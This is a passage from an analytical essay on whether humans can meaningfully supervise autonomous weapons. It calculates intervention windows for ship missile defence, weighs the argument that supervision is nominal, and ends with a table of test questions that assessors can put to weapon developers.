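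The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants faster action. During the conference, it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Three days after the decision, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026). In an earlier report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the ICRC accepted that people can exert some control by supervising a system if they can intervene and deactivate it, but said the need for direct control grows with the complexity of the task and the surroundings. On that view, a few seconds to intervene might be enough on an empty sea but not near a busy airport.

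### Calculating the intervention window

The intervention window is the time in which a human decision can still change what a weapon does. Suppose a missile flies five metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres up. The Earth's curvature hides the missile until it is about 27.6 km away, calculated as 4.12 × (√20 + √5). The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere bending radar waves. The ship's interceptor averages 600 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 5 km out. The system first spends 6 seconds combining several radar returns into a track, an estimate of the missile's position and course.

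If *D* is the detection distance, *R* the distance at which the ship must hit the missile, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *T* the time spent forming a track, the time before the last useful launch is

window = (*D* − *R*)/*v* − *R*/*u* − *T*

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the missile to reach 5 km | 75.3 s | 25.1 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | −8.3 s | −8.3 s |
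| Forming a track | −6.0 s | −6.0 s |
| **Left for the human** | **61.0 s** | **10.8 s** |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the window by more than 80%, because the interceptor and the tracking system need 14.3 seconds at either speed. At about 1,580 m/s, the human has no time. If an aircraft's radar detected the faster missile at 50 km and passed the track to the ship, the window would grow from 11 seconds to about 36.

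The crew may not want to use the whole window to decide, because a late launch can leave no time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses. The second interceptor has to leave the ship in time to hit the missile at 5 km. If the crew needs three seconds to see whether the first shot worked, it has to launch the first interceptor within 44 seconds of getting a track on the slower missile. Against the faster missile, there is no time for a second shot even if the first launch is automatic and immediate.

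These figures apply only if the weapon waits for the human before firing. A supervised weapon might fire as soon as it has a track, leaving no time to stop the launch. If the operator can destroy the interceptor in flight, the window lasts until the interceptor reaches its target, about 29 seconds for the slower missile and 15 for the faster one. Otherwise, the window for the first shot is zero at either speed. A developer who claims that a human can intervene should therefore specify when the weapon fires and whether anyone can stop the shot after launch.

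Sixty-one seconds is longer than most responses took in the driving and cockpit experiments. Eleven seconds is more than enough to react to a takeover request, which took drivers 2.7 seconds on average, and slightly longer than the seven or eight seconds drivers need to take in the traffic around them. But it is too short for some unannounced failures, such as the cockpit faults that pilots typically took 16 to 35 seconds to recognise. Checking a radar track is a different task, so these times are only a rough guide.

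The slowest responses matter here too. Suppose operators' times to recognise a wrong target and stop the attack are lognormal, like the drivers' times in the earlier example, with a median of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. About 27% of operators would then miss the 10.8-second window, and almost none would miss the 61-second one. Operators who never noticed the mistake would add to both failure rates. If four fast missiles appeared together, the crew would have an average of 2.7 seconds for each.

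### The argument that supervision is nominal

Supervision is nominal if the supervisor has a stop button but almost never changes what happens. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision of autonomous weapons becomes nominal under realistic conditions because of automation bias, short decision windows and the difference in speed between machines and people. Scharre makes a similar point about cars, writing that letting an inattentive person grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control".

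The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Against fast targets, the window lasts only seconds.
2. In that time, a supervisor cannot work out whether the machine has chosen a wrong target.
3. Nothing warns the supervisor which engagement is the wrong one.
4. A supervisor who can't tell wrong engagements from right ones will let nearly all of them go ahead.
5. The supervisor therefore prevents almost no wrong attacks.

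A missile flying at 900 m/s leaves too little time for human approval, but many weapons have slower targets. Scharre points out that asking a human before firing on people has little downside, since attackers on foot are slow compared with missiles. In eleven seconds, the missile covers 9.9 km and a person running at 5 m/s covers 55 metres. The time limit in missile defence therefore doesn't justify removing human approval from a weapon that targets people.

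ARI proposes that Congress guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. That seems short, because in the invented distribution used earlier to set a driver's time budget, about 9% of drivers would not have touched the controls within five seconds, let alone understood the situation. The proposal would exempt time-critical defences, where an exemption is most needed, and let commanders waive the rule elsewhere. For slower attacks, a much longer minimum would often have few drawbacks.

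Whether a supervisor can spot a wrong target in a few seconds depends on what the supervisor has to work out. Scharre retells an incident from the Kosovo war in 1999, when an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it remotely, using images from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the image became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer decided to ditch the weapon and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away.

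The officer therefore recognised the mistake and acted on it in about nine seconds, less time than the ship's crew would have. But he was already steering the weapon and watching the target, and he only had to judge whether a shape looked like a radar. A supervisor who looks up at a screen full of tracks has to find the doubtful one first, and its symbol may reveal nothing that the computer hasn't already taken into account. The incident shows that people closely involved in an attack can abort it within seconds, but it is little evidence of how quickly people who have only been watching could do so.

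Information that the machine lacks may matter more than a few extra seconds. Scharre compares missile defence to timed chess, where a person helping a computer added nothing when each move had to be made within 30 to 60 seconds, and could even introduce errors. But in chess the person and the computer have the same information. A ship's officer may have heard on the radio that a helicopter is returning early, and can then correct the computer's mistake without having to outthink it.

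A weapon can warn its supervisor of some errors, for example by flagging a track that is flying too slowly for a missile or sending a civilian identification signal. But a machine-learning system can be wrong with high confidence, like the image classifier Scharre describes, which identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. An alarm triggered only by the system's own uncertainty will not sound for errors like these. ARI adds that older systems such as Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, run on explicit rules that engineers can trace afterwards, whereas learned systems can fail unpredictably in conditions that differ from their training data.

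C-RAM, which protects US bases from rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks out areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A human operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. This is evidence that human approval can be practical even against fast targets. Scharre's account of C-RAM gives no response times or error rates, so it is unclear how many mistakes the operators catch and how many the automatic no-fire areas would have prevented without them.

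The premise that supervisors let every attack through fits the laboratory studies in which people followed wrong targeting advice, but a crew that had just heard about a wrongful attack might instead stop many good ones. Researchers can test for nominal supervision by comparing how often people stop wrong attacks with how often they stop right ones. If a supervisor stops 5% of each, the stops don't depend on whether the target was wrong.

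Even if all four premises hold for the first shot, the conclusion may fail for later ones. Scharre defends human supervision mainly as a fail-safe. People may not notice a failure until it has done some damage, but they can then limit further damage. Suppose a faulty weapon fires every 5 seconds and the operator needs 16 seconds to stop it. It will fire four times, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds, instead of emptying a magazine of 20. The directive's phrase about "unacceptable levels of damage" could cover this case if the four shots hit the sea, but stopping the other 16 doesn't make the supervision adequate if the first shot hits an airliner.

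This defence also requires that the operator can still reach the weapon. Scharre notes that crews work on the same ship or base as most supervised weapons, so the controls are wired in and people can physically disable the system. Remote supervisors depend on a link that an enemy can jam or hack. Designers must therefore decide whether a weapon that loses contact stops engaging new targets, which Scharre calls fail-safe, or carries on without human supervision, which he calls fail-deadly.

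### Trained crews on alert

Stopping an attack is physically easier than taking over a car. The operator presses one button and doesn't have to steer afterwards, so there is no equivalent of the long period of unsteady control that follows many driving takeovers. Professional test drivers took over in just over a second on average, so pressing a button within reach should take very little of an eleven-second window. But when a failure is unannounced, most of the delay comes from noticing and understanding the problem, and a simpler control doesn't shorten that.

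Training and alertness can reduce that delay. The US military must certify that operators understand a weapon's capabilities and have trained to use it lawfully. CNAS (2015) argues that proper training, good design and testing together help keep weapons controllable. A warship's crew also has more reason to pay attention than a commuter does, and several people may be watching the same tracks. Drivers' experience therefore probably understates what a good crew can do.

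A crew on alert for missiles will react faster to one, but may also be more willing to believe that a doubtful track is a missile. Most hours on watch are uneventful, even in a war, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Training did not protect airline pilots from the effects of surprise. Scharre adds that training has to exercise judgement and the unit has to hold people responsible for using it, or the human will be in the loop "in name only". A training certificate can't show that the human has more than this nominal role unless the crew's performance is also tested.

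### Decisions before the attack

People can also control a fast weapon before any missile appears. A captain might restrict automatic fire to one sector, or to objects flying faster than 250 m/s and lower than 100 metres, and turn on the automatic mode only after an intelligence warning. The captain can spend an hour on these decisions. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, argues that human control works best across the whole targeting process, of which the final decision to fire is only one part. Setting limits in advance also fits Bainbridge's rule that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response.

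McFarland adds in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that armed forces already accept weapons that nobody can stop. Some missiles can't be guided after launch, and mines may lie unsupervised for a long time. McFarland suggests treating the legal need for human intervention as a matter of managing risk, since an autonomous weapon may reduce people's ability to intervene without making an unlawful outcome more likely. But mines aren't necessarily safe just because militaries tolerate them, and a missile a person has aimed at one target can do less unexpected damage than a system that keeps choosing new targets.

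Control in advance is the best reply to the argument that supervision is nominal, because it doesn't depend on anyone thinking quickly. But Scharre divides control into predicting what a system will do and correcting it when the prediction fails, and zones and modes rely on prediction. They prevent the mistakes the captain foresaw, but the captain may not have foreseen a rescue helicopter crossing the sector ten minutes later. The crew then has to remember the settings and change them in time, and experienced airline pilots often failed to notice which mode their automation was in.

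The directive uses "operator supervision" to mean the ability to end an engagement, so settings made an hour earlier also don't count. If a ship's defences are safe mainly because of their zones, the navy should test the zones and say that safety depends mainly on them, instead of citing the operator as the safeguard.

### When holding fire is safe

A planned strike can usually wait for approval, but waiting to fire at an approaching missile may get the crew killed. Designers therefore let some defensive weapons fire unless a person objects.

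Where holding fire is dangerous, even a supervisor who catches most mistakes can do more harm than good. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 engagements by a missile defence system are wrong. The supervisor stops 80 of those, but also stops 1% of the right ones, which is 999. About 12 missiles go unopposed for every wrong attack the supervisor prevents, so the supervisor is worth having only if a wrong attack is on average more than about 12 times as bad as an unopposed missile. That is possible, because some of those missiles would miss or meet another defence, while a wrong shot at an airliner could kill hundreds of people, but the 80% success rate alone is not enough to judge it.

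The balance changes in peacetime, when real attacks are rare and most aircraft near a ship are harmless, so a much larger share of the machine's proposed attacks would be wrong. If half were wrong, the same supervisor would stop 80 wrong attacks for every right one. A navy could therefore require approval in peacetime and allow automatic fire during a confirmed attack. The decision to switch modes would then matter more than most individual vetoes, and the captain would usually have more than eleven seconds to make it.

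### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can put the following questions to anyone who claims that a human supervises a weapon.

| Question | Trial that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How long is the window in the fastest attack the weapon has to meet? | Calculate it from detection distance and speeds, then time it in live tests, including delays in the display |
| When is it too late to stop a shot? | Order aborts at different moments before and after launch, and record the latest that works |
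| Do operators notice a wrong target without a prompt? | Plant one after a long run of correct targets, late in a normal watch, and count everyone who never reacts |
| Can they tell wrong targets from right ones? | Mix both under the same time limit and compare how often operators stop each |
| What do they know that the machine doesn't? | Repeat the trial without their radio, camera or other separate source and see whether they catch fewer errors |
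| Can they cope with a large attack? | Repeat it with several missiles at once and one harmless aircraft among them |
| How much damage comes before the stop? | Let a simulated fault select one wrong target after another, and count the shots |
| What happens if the link fails? | Cut it before and during an engagement |
| Do the crew's zones and modes stay suitable? | Move civilian traffic into an approved zone and see whether anyone changes the settings |

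In each simulated engagement, the researchers should also record what would have happened without a supervisor. The difference between that outcome and the actual one is the supervisor's contribution. A weapon that makes few mistakes might do well in every trial even if its supervisor never prevents a mistake. The developer could then claim that the weapon is reliable, but not that a human keeps it safe.

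Rare errors need a separate estimate. Scharre notes that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces per encounter could make hundreds of these attacks in a campaign with millions of encounters, even though the rate sounds safe. If supervisors stopped 80% of them, about 60 would still occur in a campaign with three million encounters.

The developer should then state the claim with its limits, for example that 90% of trained operators can stop a wrong engagement before launch if the missile flies no faster than 300 m/s and no more than two tracks need a decision at once. A commander warned of faster missiles or a larger attack would know that the claim no longer applies.
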